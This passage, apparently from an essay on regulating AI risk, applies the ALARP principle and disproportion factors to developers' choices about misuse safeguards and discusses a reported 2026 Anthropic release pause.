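A developer under ALARP would be tempted to argue the same way. Suppose five developers' models each help criminals do £10 million of harm a year, and a safeguard would cost each developer £8 million. If only one adopts it, most of the criminals switch to another model, so it prevents only £2 million of harm. The cost is four times the benefit, so at a disproportion factor of 3 the developer may refuse. All five can refuse on the same grounds. Yet if they all adopted the safeguard, they would spend £40 million to prevent £50 million of harm, which would pass even an ordinary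 cost-benefit analysis.

Raising the factor to 10 would make each developer act in this example. It would not be enough if 95% of the criminals switched, because the ratio would then be 16. A regulator could solve the problem more reliably by requiring every developer to count the full £10 million. This would treat competitors equally, as HSE's rule on ability to pay does.

Developers can also act without waiting for a regulator. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models at the end of November 2026 so that safety and security measures could keep up. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), announced the pause in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* and argued there that developers' choices largely determine the size of the risk, so people should ask how to build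 AI as well as whether to. The pause reduces the risk from Anthropic's own unreleased models, but its effect on the total risk depends on whether other developers slow down or take over the customers who would have used those models.
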